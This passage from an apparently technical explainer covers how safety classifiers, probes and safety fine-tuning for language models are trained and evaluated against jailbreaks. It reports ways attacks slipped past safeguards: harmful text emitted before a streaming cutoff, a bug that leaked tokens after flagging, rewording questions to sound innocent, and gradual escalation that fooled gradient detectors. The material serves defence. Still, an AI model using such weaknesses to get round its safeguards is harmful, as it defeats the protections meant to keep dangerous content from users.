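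A streaming classifier can identify a harmful answer correctly but too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this on about 10,000 outputs from attacks, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, then had a language model judge the text before the cutoff. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of attempts. Adding these to the attacks that the system never blocked raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

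Software around the classifier can cause the same problem. During the bounty programme, a bug let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and better labels wouldn't have fixed it.

### A probe on the guarded model's activations

A linear probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds the results to get a logit. The guarded model's parameters don't change. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer, and using fewer layers gave worse results.

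A probe adds little computation. For example, a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many. But the probe's weights apply only to one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the guarded model has to train the probe again.

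A single token can produce a misleadingly high logit, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. The probe then gives a high score only when the evidence is consistent across tokens. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

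### Giving most of the weight to the suspicious part

If every token counts equally, exchange-level labels create the shared-prefix problem from the previous section. When a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same text, training pushes the score for that text towards 50%.

The 2026 classifiers use a softmax-weighted loss to reduce this effect:

loss = sum over t of w_t × cross-entropy(y, p_t)

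w_t = exp(z_t ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all positions s of exp(z_s ÷ τ)

Here z_t is the smoothed logit at position t. The weights add up to 1, and higher logits get more weight. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, suppose a harmful exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −4, −3 and 3. The exponentials of these logits are about 0.018, 0.050 and 20.086. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 20.154, gives the weights.

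| Position | Logit | Estimate (p) | Weight | Loss before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.09% | 4.02 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.25% | 3.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 99.66% | 0.05 |

With equal weights, the average loss would be 2.37, almost all of it from the two harmless positions. With softmax weights, it is only 0.06, because the last position gets about 99.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss. At a temperature of 10, the last position would get only 49% of the weight, and much of the loss from the harmless positions would return.

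The second exchange is harmless, with the same first two positions and a final logit of −4. The next table sums the losses over both exchanges for two probes, one that confidently scores the shared opening as harmless and one that gives it a 50% chance of harm.

| Score on the shared opening | Total loss, equal weights | Total loss, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently harmless (logits −4 and −3) | 2.40 | 0.10 |
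| 50% (both logits 0) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Equal weighting favours the 50% score, while softmax weighting strongly favours the confident score. The developer doesn't need to mark where the harm begins to get this result.

The weighting also increases the loss from false alarms. If the exchange with logits of −4, −3 and 3 were harmless, its loss would be 3.04, compared with 1.04 under equal weighting. This suits a streaming classifier, because one high score is enough to stop an answer.

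However, the loss can't identify which words made an exchange harmful, so the training data still needs hard negatives.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the weighting and the smoothing separately and together on attacks by human red teamers. Each lowered the attack success rate, and the combination lowered it most. The combination also worked better than Sharma and colleagues' gradual switch to the highest score. These tests covered probes on one guarded model, so a fine-tuned language model might benefit less.

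### How much do size and data help?

Sharma and colleagues measured how many attacks their classifiers caught at a fixed limit on false positives. They varied one factor at a time.

| Factor | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, same amount of data | Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks |
| Data volume | Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers trained on subsets of the data | More data gave substantial improvements |
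| Augmentations | More kinds of altered copies, using a quarter of the training tokens | Performance generally improved |

Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of altered prompt that they hadn't been trained on. Altered copies may help most when data is limited, and the augmentation experiment doesn't show how much they add to the full dataset.

Output classifiers did better on the supposedly unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Only the prompts were unfamiliar, and the answers may have resembled the training data. Some of these attacks also made the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

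Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about 25% of their exchange data and found that more examples didn't improve it. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges produced by testers who hadn't contributed to the training data, the probe stopped more attacks than a small separate classifier and almost as many as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

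A probe can only weigh activations that the guarded model already computes, so it probably stops improving with more labels much sooner than a fine-tuned language model does. The 25% figure comes from one probe and one very large synthetic dataset, so it doesn't mean that developers can discard three-quarters of their labels, particularly if the discarded labels include their only examples of a rare harm.

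### Exchange classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier also worked well on prompts and responses together, so they used it as an exchange classifier without training it specifically for that task.

In the red-team comparison with separate input and output classifiers, testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

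| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack, as reported by testers | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

With counts this small, chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally easy to break and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The comparison is even less certain because testers build on their earlier attempts, so their queries aren't independent.

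The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that using different models made much difference, because earlier work found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. Their reasoning is reasonable, but running both systems on the same model would have settled the question.

Later results make it more likely that the exchange format has a real advantage. A cascade of exchange classifiers had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and the final production system had 1 in 198,000. The format can't explain all of the improvement, because those systems also used newer classifiers and the team had changed the questions and the rewards.

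### Two-stage cascades

The lightweight first stage of a cascade can raise many false alarms, because a more accurate second stage checks them before anything reaches the user. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples.

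In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. Only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have reduced it by a factor of three on its own, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

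Since most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, the team replaced it with the probe. The production system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier and combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final logit is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%. This system used roughly 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

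Combining the scores also stopped more attacks than either classifier did alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe added more new information. The team used the test set to choose the best weights for the scores, which usually makes results look slightly too good. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect here is probably small.

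### Long conversations

The simplest way to classify a long conversation is to give the classifier all of it as one text. This keeps the whole conversation, but the attention mechanism in a standard language model compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and requires about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer.

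*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes Zscaler's classifier, which avoids most of this work with a hierarchical design. A small language model first processes each message separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer for the same 24 messages. It summarizes each message as a list of numbers and keeps a similar list for each token. A second network then compares the message summaries, and can also use the token lists when a particular phrase matters. This network gives the whole conversation a single score, and training applies ordinary binary cross-entropy to that score.

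Zscaler removed parts of the second network to measure what each contributed. All four versions in the table used the same kind of model to process the messages.

| How the classifier combines messages | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Draws on individual tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Compares message summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
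| Does both | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Averaging does badly because one suspicious message among 20 ordinary ones makes up only about a twentieth of the average. Comparing the summaries accounts for most of the improvement in jailbreaks caught, while access to individual tokens mainly reduces false alarms. These results are good evidence that the design works on Zscaler's benchmark, but the benchmark takes most of its harmless conversations from the same collections as the training data.

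The paper doesn't show that hierarchical classifiers beat full-context ones. Its "Concatenation" baseline, a Llama model that caught 36.2% of jailbreaks, received only the last four turns. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3%, but the paper presents it as an existing commercial model, not a classifier trained on Zscaler's data. A fair test would train one classifier of each kind on the same conversations.

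Full-context reading also takes less computation than the comparison count alone would indicate, because in a live chat many classifiers can store their work on earlier messages and process only the new text. The hierarchical classifier's limits would exclude a lot of real material. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average input of about 19,300 tokens, more than three times the maximum for Zscaler's classifier.

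### Keeping only the user's messages

Shortening the conversation before classifying it also saves work. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) deletes the model's answers and combines the user's messages into a single text. The training set has only 779 conversations, 385 unsafe and 394 safe, with an average of 10.6 user messages each.

Kim reports that this needs 93 times fewer tokens for training, 169,000 instead of 15.7 million. Almost half of the larger figure comes from generating answers for conversations that lack them. The rest applies only if the developer trains on every opening of every conversation. A developer who already has the answers and trains on each full conversation once would need perhaps nine times fewer tokens. At test time, the shortened conversations were about 18 times shorter than the originals.

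Kim trained three existing classifiers on full conversations and on three shortened formats. The table gives the average share of attacks the classifiers caught on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
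| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The 93.8% result is impressive for such a small dataset, but it is the only case where shortening helped. Changing the bullets to numbers reduced it to 33.6%, although the users' words were the same. This suggests that the classifier relied heavily on formatting and had not learned to recognise harmful intent.

Chance may also have strongly affected these results. Kim repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. Nemotron's results with the bulleted list ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% across seeds. The best Qwen3Guard result used different seeds from every other experiment, so it is harder to compare with the others.

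Kim reports no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On a separate, smaller set of 195 conversations, LlamaGuard caught 98% of attacks in every format and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of harmless conversations, but it caught at most a quarter of the attacks in SafeDialBench.

Deleting the answers also removes evidence of whether the model refused a request or had already started to help. Shortened conversations might still work for a first stage that uses little compute, but a developer would need to test them on plenty of harmless conversations beforehand.

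### Detecting jailbreaks from gradients

Some detectors need very few labelled examples. GradSafe, a method for single prompts, pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how each of the guarded model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. GradSafe averages the gradients from a few known unsafe prompts and scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that average. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

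In September 2026, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested this on conversations (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*). They scored overlapping windows of consecutive user messages and took the highest score. The attacks were the 537 human-written conversations that Scale released in 2024.

With windows of three messages, the area under the ROC curve was 0.98 when the harmless examples were 183 synthetic conversations. It dropped to 0.76 with 2,000 WildChat conversations. At a threshold set on the synthetic data, the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations and 91% of the WildChat ones.

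Realism explains only part of the difference. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, while the team had matched the WildChat sample to the length of the attacks. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak text, so they may have been mislabelled as "harmless". Even so, a detector that flags nine in ten conversations would be useless, and a developer who had tested it only on synthetic chats would have expected it to work.

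The next table gives the area under the ROC curve against WildChat. The last column uses 149 successful attacks that an automated system generated by escalating gradually.

| Messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 | Automated escalation, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

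Adding context made detection worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the gradients from ordinary messages obscure the gradient from a suspicious one. But dilution can't be a general rule about conversations, because scoring all the messages together worked best on Qwen, although every result there was close to chance.

Scores below 0.5 mean that the successful escalation attacks usually looked safer to the detector than ordinary chats. Users in these attacks wrote politely and asked about related subjects. The harmful content appeared mainly in the model's answers, which the detector never received. The team tried three ways to correct for the surrounding conversation, including building the reference direction from multi-turn examples, but none worked better than the simple version.

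These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a monitor with the whole history missed far fewer split tasks. That monitor was a language model, which could infer how the requests fitted together, and it also received the agent's actions. GradSafe compares a combined gradient with a direction learned from single prompts, so its training doesn't cover how one message changes the meaning of another.

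## How is the same data used to fine-tune the model itself?

A developer turns a classifier record into a fine-tuning record for the guarded model by adding a target response, the answer the model should give. The prompt can stay the same, and the label helps the developer decide what kind of response to write.

### From a label to a target response

The table converts three of the invented examples from earlier sections.

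| Classifier record | Label | Target in the SFT record |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a text that poses as a neighbour's bank and asks for her card number | Harmful | A refusal that offers help with reporting such texts |
| "How can I read my texts on my laptop?" | Harmless | Full instructions |
| Three ordinary questions about bank alerts and Ruth, then a request for a message that poses as her bank | Harmful | Ordinary answers to the first three questions and a refusal at the fourth |

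A prompt's label doesn't determine which response the model should be trained to give. Under the Aegis 2.0 policy, the woman who has started hurting herself again and the fraudster have both written unsafe prompts. But the woman needs a referral to a crisis line and probably some help talking to her sister. The journalist who asks about illegal laboratories should get a general account without a working procedure. If a developer paired every sensitive prompt with the same standard refusal, the model would learn to refuse all three people.

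Some datasets already contain answers that a model could be trained to give. Campbell and colleagues took the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, and paired each unsafe answer with every safe answer to the same prompt. A prompt with three of each gives nine pairs. They used these pairs to train small add-ons that rewrite harmful answers, but a developer could also fine-tune a chatbot on just the prompts and safe answers.

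However, an answer labelled "safe" may still be a poor one to train on. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested public preference datasets, which give two answers to each prompt and record which is better. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the preferred answers gave harmful answers to 66% of plain harmful requests, compared with 59% for the same model without any safety data. The model without safety data was worse at resisting well-known jailbreaks, though. The researchers suspect that the preferred answer was often only the less bad of the two.

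Preference training uses such pairs more directly. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the harmful answers in a classifier's dataset become examples of what to avoid. *TRACE*, the paper on prompting Llama Guard 3, describes Red-Queen-Guard, a safety-tuned model whose developers used 11,200 multi-turn pairs. A much larger Llama model wrote the safe answers.

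### Harmful prompts need harmless counterparts

*WildTeaming at Scale* also introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with target responses. It has four groups: 50,050 direct harmful prompts, 50,050 direct harmless prompts, 82,728 harmful prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, and 78,706 harmless prompts in the same style. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful answers for the harmless ones. For each jailbreak-style harmful prompt, the researchers reused the refusal written for its direct version.

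They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, with and without WildJailbreak data. They had first removed refusals from the general data because some responses declined at first and then complied. The full mixture added 50,000 examples from each WildJailbreak group, and other versions left some groups out. All figures are percentages except the last column, which is a chat quality score out of 10.

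| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 5.84 |
| All four groups | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 6.29 |
| Harmful groups only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 | 6.06 |
| Direct groups only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.21 |
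| Jailbreak-style groups only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 6.16 |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to refuse the style, which is the same mistake a classifier makes when its training data lacks hard negatives. Refusals on XSTest rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, because its prompts sound dangerous but don't imitate jailbreaks. A developer who relied on that test alone might have released the model.

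Training on direct harmful requests gave little protection against disguised ones. Even when training used all four groups, the success on disguised requests was partly because the test prompts were made by the same method as the training data. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by people, attack success fell from 66% to 14%, a large improvement but with many more failures than on the disguised test prompts.

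The model lost little general ability. Its chat quality rose, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. Adding 2,000 safety examples made the model much safer, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for it to respond correctly more than 95% of the time on their safety tests.

These results are from a 2023 model, and later models start with far more safety training. The lesson about harmless counterparts probably still holds, because it depends more on which behaviour the data reinforces than on the model.

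### Partial answers as targets

Every harmful prompt in WildJailbreak has a refusal as its target. This is a poor fit for dual-use questions, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed the targets for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response:

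- a direct answer to a harmless question
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail
- a refusal with a brief reason and a constructive alternative

To make the SFT records, the team adds the relevant policy to each prompt and has a reasoning model reason about it before answering. The record keeps the reasoning and the answer but drops the policy from the prompt. The training target therefore includes a judgement about the request as well as a response. A second model, which is given the policy, filters out records with unsafe answers.

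Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model generates answers and training favours those with a higher reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. A refusal that suggests a useful alternative might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6.

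Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and generated four answers to each. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were, on average, more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale than the other model's.

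Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition. The human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers who hadn't been given OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, OpenAI's automatic grader rated the two models equally safe and the new one about half a point more helpful.

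The experiment changed the SFT targets and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain from rewriting the targets alone. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar, wider shift towards safe responses that include explanations and alternatives.

### Which words carry the loss?

In SFT on conversations, developers usually calculate the loss only on the model's answers:

loss = −(1 ÷ M) × sum over answer tokens of ln p(token | everything before it)

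M is the number of answer tokens. The user's messages affect the probabilities because they are part of "everything before it", but the loss doesn't include the tokens in those messages. Otherwise, the model would also learn to write users' messages.

In the conversation about Ruth, suppose the three ordinary answers have 200 tokens each and the refusal has 40. The refusal then makes up 40 of the 640 answer tokens, so it gets about 6% of the weight in the loss. A developer could calculate the loss on the refusal alone, but then the model would not be trained to answer the harmless opening. It might also learn to refuse questions about banks and elderly neighbours.

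A better option is to keep the ordinary answers and give the last answer more weight. The developer should also add the harmless version of the conversation, in which the fourth message asks how to warn Ruth about scams. The two conversations share their first three turns, so the model has to use the fourth message to decide whether to refuse.

If the loss includes harmful answers from the middle of a conversation, training makes the model more likely to produce such answers. The developer can exclude them from the loss or replace them with refusals, but the user's next message may not make sense after a refusal. Ending the conversation at the refusal avoids this.

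### Why refusing the first message may not be enough

Supervised fine-tuning improves the model's responses in the contexts that appear in the data. Suppose every training prompt is the first message of a conversation. A model that refuses harmful requests wherever they occur would then have the same training loss as one that refuses them only in the first message.

*TRACE*, a second 2026 paper, by Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues, proves a formal version of this point. A low loss on single prompts puts no useful limit on the risk over a conversation without assumptions about how well the training contexts represent later ones. Single-prompt training may still work on later turns, but a low loss alone doesn't guarantee it.

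The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 400 harmful single prompts with safe answers. The average success rate of seven kinds of multi-turn attack was 59.9% before this training and 60.3% after it. The training didn't reliably stop single-prompt attacks either. One kind's success rate rose from 18.6% to 25.9%, while another's fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. The model may have learned very little from such a small dataset.

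The same 400 prompts were much more useful with a different training method, which also used a harmful answer to each prompt. The method gives extra weight to the parts of a safe answer that lead towards a refusal. To find them, it compares the original model with a copy that researchers have altered to suppress refusals. For each token, r is how much more likely the original model makes it, measured in logarithms. The weight then depends on a running total, worked out from the end of the answer backwards:

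G at this token = r at this token + λ × G at the next token

Suppose λ = 0.5 and an answer has two tokens with r values of 2 and 3. The first token's total is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and the second's is 3. The first token gets more weight because it leads to the second. The method also makes likely harmful continuations less probable and discourages large changes to the model.

Average multi-turn attack success fell to 27.1%. With λ set to 0, so that only each token's own r counted, attack success was 43.6%. Models from two other families improved by similar amounts, so the result is less likely to depend on settings chosen for Llama. Training on single prompts can therefore improve behaviour later in a conversation, at least with this kind of training.

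The improvement came with many more needless refusals. On XSTest, the Llama model refused 17.2% of safe prompts, up from 5.5%. Its score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, fell by about one point. A milder setting reduced the refusal rate to 12.2%, with an attack success rate of 31.3%. A company with mostly ordinary users might reasonably reject both versions.

### Training on whole conversations

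The more direct remedy is to include later turns in the training data. *X-Teaming* (2025) tested this with XGuard-Train, its dataset of simulated jailbreak conversations, in which refusals replace the harmful answers from successful attacks. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either general data alone or a 2:1 mixture of safety and general data. The safety data was either a 14,000-conversation subset of XGuard-Train or an older dataset, SafeMTData. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

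| Training data | X-Teaming attacks | X-Teaming attacks, larger budget | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 80.5 | Not reported | 44.0 |
| General data and SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7 | 8.9 |
| General data and XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 |

SafeMTData came from ActorAttack and XGuard-Train from X-Teaming, and each dataset worked best against the system that had generated it. The paper criticises SafeMTData for fitting one kind of attack too closely, but the same may be true of XGuard-Train. The best evidence that XGuard-Train helps more generally is the drop from 44.0% to 18.9% against ActorAttack. In the larger-budget results, a persistent attacker could still succeed about half the time.

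The paper reports that the Llama model kept its general abilities, and its score on school mathematics problems stayed at 59%. But Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the same problems fell from 70% to 63% with XGuard-Train and to 33% with SafeMTData. A developer would need to check each model separately and might have to add more mathematics to the general data.

Over-refusal in long conversations is harder to judge. XGuard-Train has no harmless conversations that develop like attacks, so a model could learn to refuse whenever a conversation becomes complicated. A test with single prompts wouldn't detect this. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which covers conversations with images, used a training set that was 40% health and financial advice without any refusals. Its full method reduced attack success on a Qwen model from 48.9% to 28.1% while improving helpfulness, and the paper credits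 the advice data with part of that improvement.

### Does a separate classifier work better?

Sharma and colleagues compared several levels of protection on a random 10% of the prompts from Anthropic's bounty programme. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give to the original question.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
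| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Harmlessness training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, made little difference on these prompts. They succeeded 16% of the time against a model that doesn't refuse and 14% of the time against the trained model. The testers had written them to get past a system with classifiers, and many had changed the question until it sounded innocent. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why the rate was low even for the model that doesn't refuse, since it often answered a question that was no longer the dangerous one. The 14% therefore isn't a good estimate of how often attackers would succeed if they targeted the trained model directly.

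The team's automated test on chemical weapons is closer to that situation. The team first removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Classifiers then cut the success rate of the remaining attacks from 86% to under 5%.

Although the starting rates were very different, the classifiers removed about 96% of the remaining successes in the first test and about 95% in the second. This is strong evidence that they added a lot of protection to these models against these attacks. However, the first test used the early prototype, which refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable.

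Neither test compares two uses of the same data, because the classifiers were trained on data made for one narrow subject, while the harmlessness training covered many kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues also didn't test the classifiers on a helpful-only model, so the results don't show how much harmlessness training adds once classifiers are in place.

Yan and colleagues found the opposite ranking on multi-turn attacks when they compared five external guardrails with three methods that change the model's own parameters. Across three datasets, the area under the ROC curve was 0.65 to 0.82 for the guardrails and 0.82 to 0.90 for the modified models. The guardrails also wrongly flagged 12% to 24% of harmless conversations, compared with 4% to 9% for the modified models.

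But these guardrails judged each turn independently, a disadvantage on this task. SafeDream, the team's own external detector, tracks the whole conversation and scored 0.91 to 0.92. So access to the conversation history seems to matter more here than whether the safeguard is inside or outside the model.

### Combining the two

Most developers who can fine-tune their model have good reasons to use both fine-tuning and a classifier. The model can give the woman who hurts herself a thoughtful reply, whereas a classifier can only flag her message. A trained model also handles everyday harms without the cost of running a second system. But a developer can retrain a classifier or change its threshold within days, without the risk of making the guarded model worse at mathematics. This makes classifiers particularly useful for catastrophic-risk domains, where a newly discovered attack needs a quick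 response. A company that rents a closed model may be unable to fine-tune it, which leaves an external classifier as the main option.

Using the same data to train the classifier and fine-tune the model saves money, but it can leave both with the same gaps, much as annotator models can share mistakes. Suppose the model and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and half of those misses are the same attacks, of a kind absent from the shared data. Even if their other misses are independent, about 5.3% of all attacks get past both, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent.

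Shared labels can cause the same problem. Campbell and colleagues labelled all their training answers with a guardrail model, Granite Guardian. If Granite Guardian labels a harmful answer as harmless, their system learns to leave similar answers unchanged. An operator who also used Granite Guardian to check the final output would probably let those answers through. Unnecessary refusals are just as hard to notice. If a badly written rule causes the model to refuse a harmless question and the classifier to flag it, their agreement makes the refusal look justified.

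Safeguards trained on similar data can still complement each other. Anthropic's linear probe and its larger classifiers learned from the same kind of synthetic data but worked better in combination. None of these experiments compares training a model and its classifier on shared data with training them on separate data, so the size of the risk is unknown. A developer could reduce the risk with little extra work by using different models to generate the two training sets, and by keeping some human-written attacks out of both to test the combined system.

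## How can one tell whether the data produced a good classifier?

Developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many of them the classifier gets right. The score depends heavily on which examples they keep out and what share of them is harmful.

### What to keep out of training

The simplest way to get a test set is to split the data at random, with perhaps 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. Suppose a developer has made four altered copies of every generated request, such as translations and paraphrases. If the split treats all five versions as separate examples, a version in the test set has a 1 − 0.2^4 = 99.8% chance of having at least one other version in the training set. The classifier can then score well by recognising reworded requests from training, even though a new attacker won't write variations on the developer's examples.

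Putting all versions of a request on the same side of the train-test split keeps near-copies of training examples out of the test set. But the test examples still come from the same generator, testers and few weeks as the training examples. A harder and more informative test withholds a whole group from training, such as all the examples from one generator.

| What to withhold | What the test measures | Common mistake |
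|---|---|---|
| A family of attacks | Detection of unfamiliar techniques | Training on close variants of the same technique |
| Some of the red teamers | Detection of people with different habits | Putting one tester's attempts in both sets |
| A topic | Detection of harm on an unfamiliar subject | Withholding only harmful topics |
| A language | Detection in languages without training data | Testing only on machine translations |
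| The latest months | Performance on newer traffic | Using those months to choose the threshold |

To withhold a family of attacks, a developer needs a list of families. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, plans to implement attacks in every branch of its jailbreak taxonomy. With such a list, a developer could leave out one branch at a time, retrain the classifier and report the worst result as well as the average.

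MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark also measures how far a model's safety score drops under attack. None of the 39 models tested scored as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. A developer could calculate the same drop for a classifier. If it catches 95% of plain harmful requests, 90% of those disguised with familiar techniques and 60% of those disguised with a technique withheld from training, it has mostly learned to recognise particular techniques.

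The choice of red teamers can change the conclusion. In the bounty programme for their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a developer who had relied on the bounty results alone would have overestimated the system.

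Tests should cover harmless topics as thoroughly as harmful ones. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged far more graduate-level chemistry questions than easier ones, so a test with only the easier questions would have missed a serious problem. When a test covers other languages, native speakers should write some of the examples, because a translated request often keeps the phrasing of the English original.

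A withheld group stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to make decisions. If the classifier misses a new kind of attack and the developer adds training examples until it passes, the next score will be too high. One remedy is to keep a final test set that the developer uses only once, just before release.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones.

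| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,490 | 999,990 |

Only 9.5 of about 510 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. This share is the classifier's precision, and it depends on how common harm is. On a test set that is half harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 97 out of 100. On this service's traffic, the F1 would be about 4.

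Catching all 10 harmful conversations would hardly help, because only 2.0% of the classifier's flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct at the current detection rate, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.001%, or one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

Blocking can be justified even when precision is low. The classifier wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 2,000, and most of the people affected can rephrase or do without the answer. Those errors seem acceptable if the classifier also stops nine attempts to make a biological weapon, but not if it only stops nine rude jokes.

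False alarms tend to concentrate on certain subjects, so some users are wrongly blocked more often than the overall rate suggests. If all 500 false alarms fell on 10,000 conversations about chemistry, the classifier would wrongly block 5% of them. Closing accounts after a single flag would be indefensible, since about 53 innocent people would lose their accounts for every guilty person who did. Waiting for a second flag helps less than one might expect, because a chemistry teacher who triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again.

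Human reviewers could handle this volume. At five minutes each, 510 flags take about 42 hours, or roughly one working week per million conversations. But only one flagged conversation in 54 is harmful, and people who rarely find anything may start to skim. The operator can check for this by adding known harmful examples to the queue.

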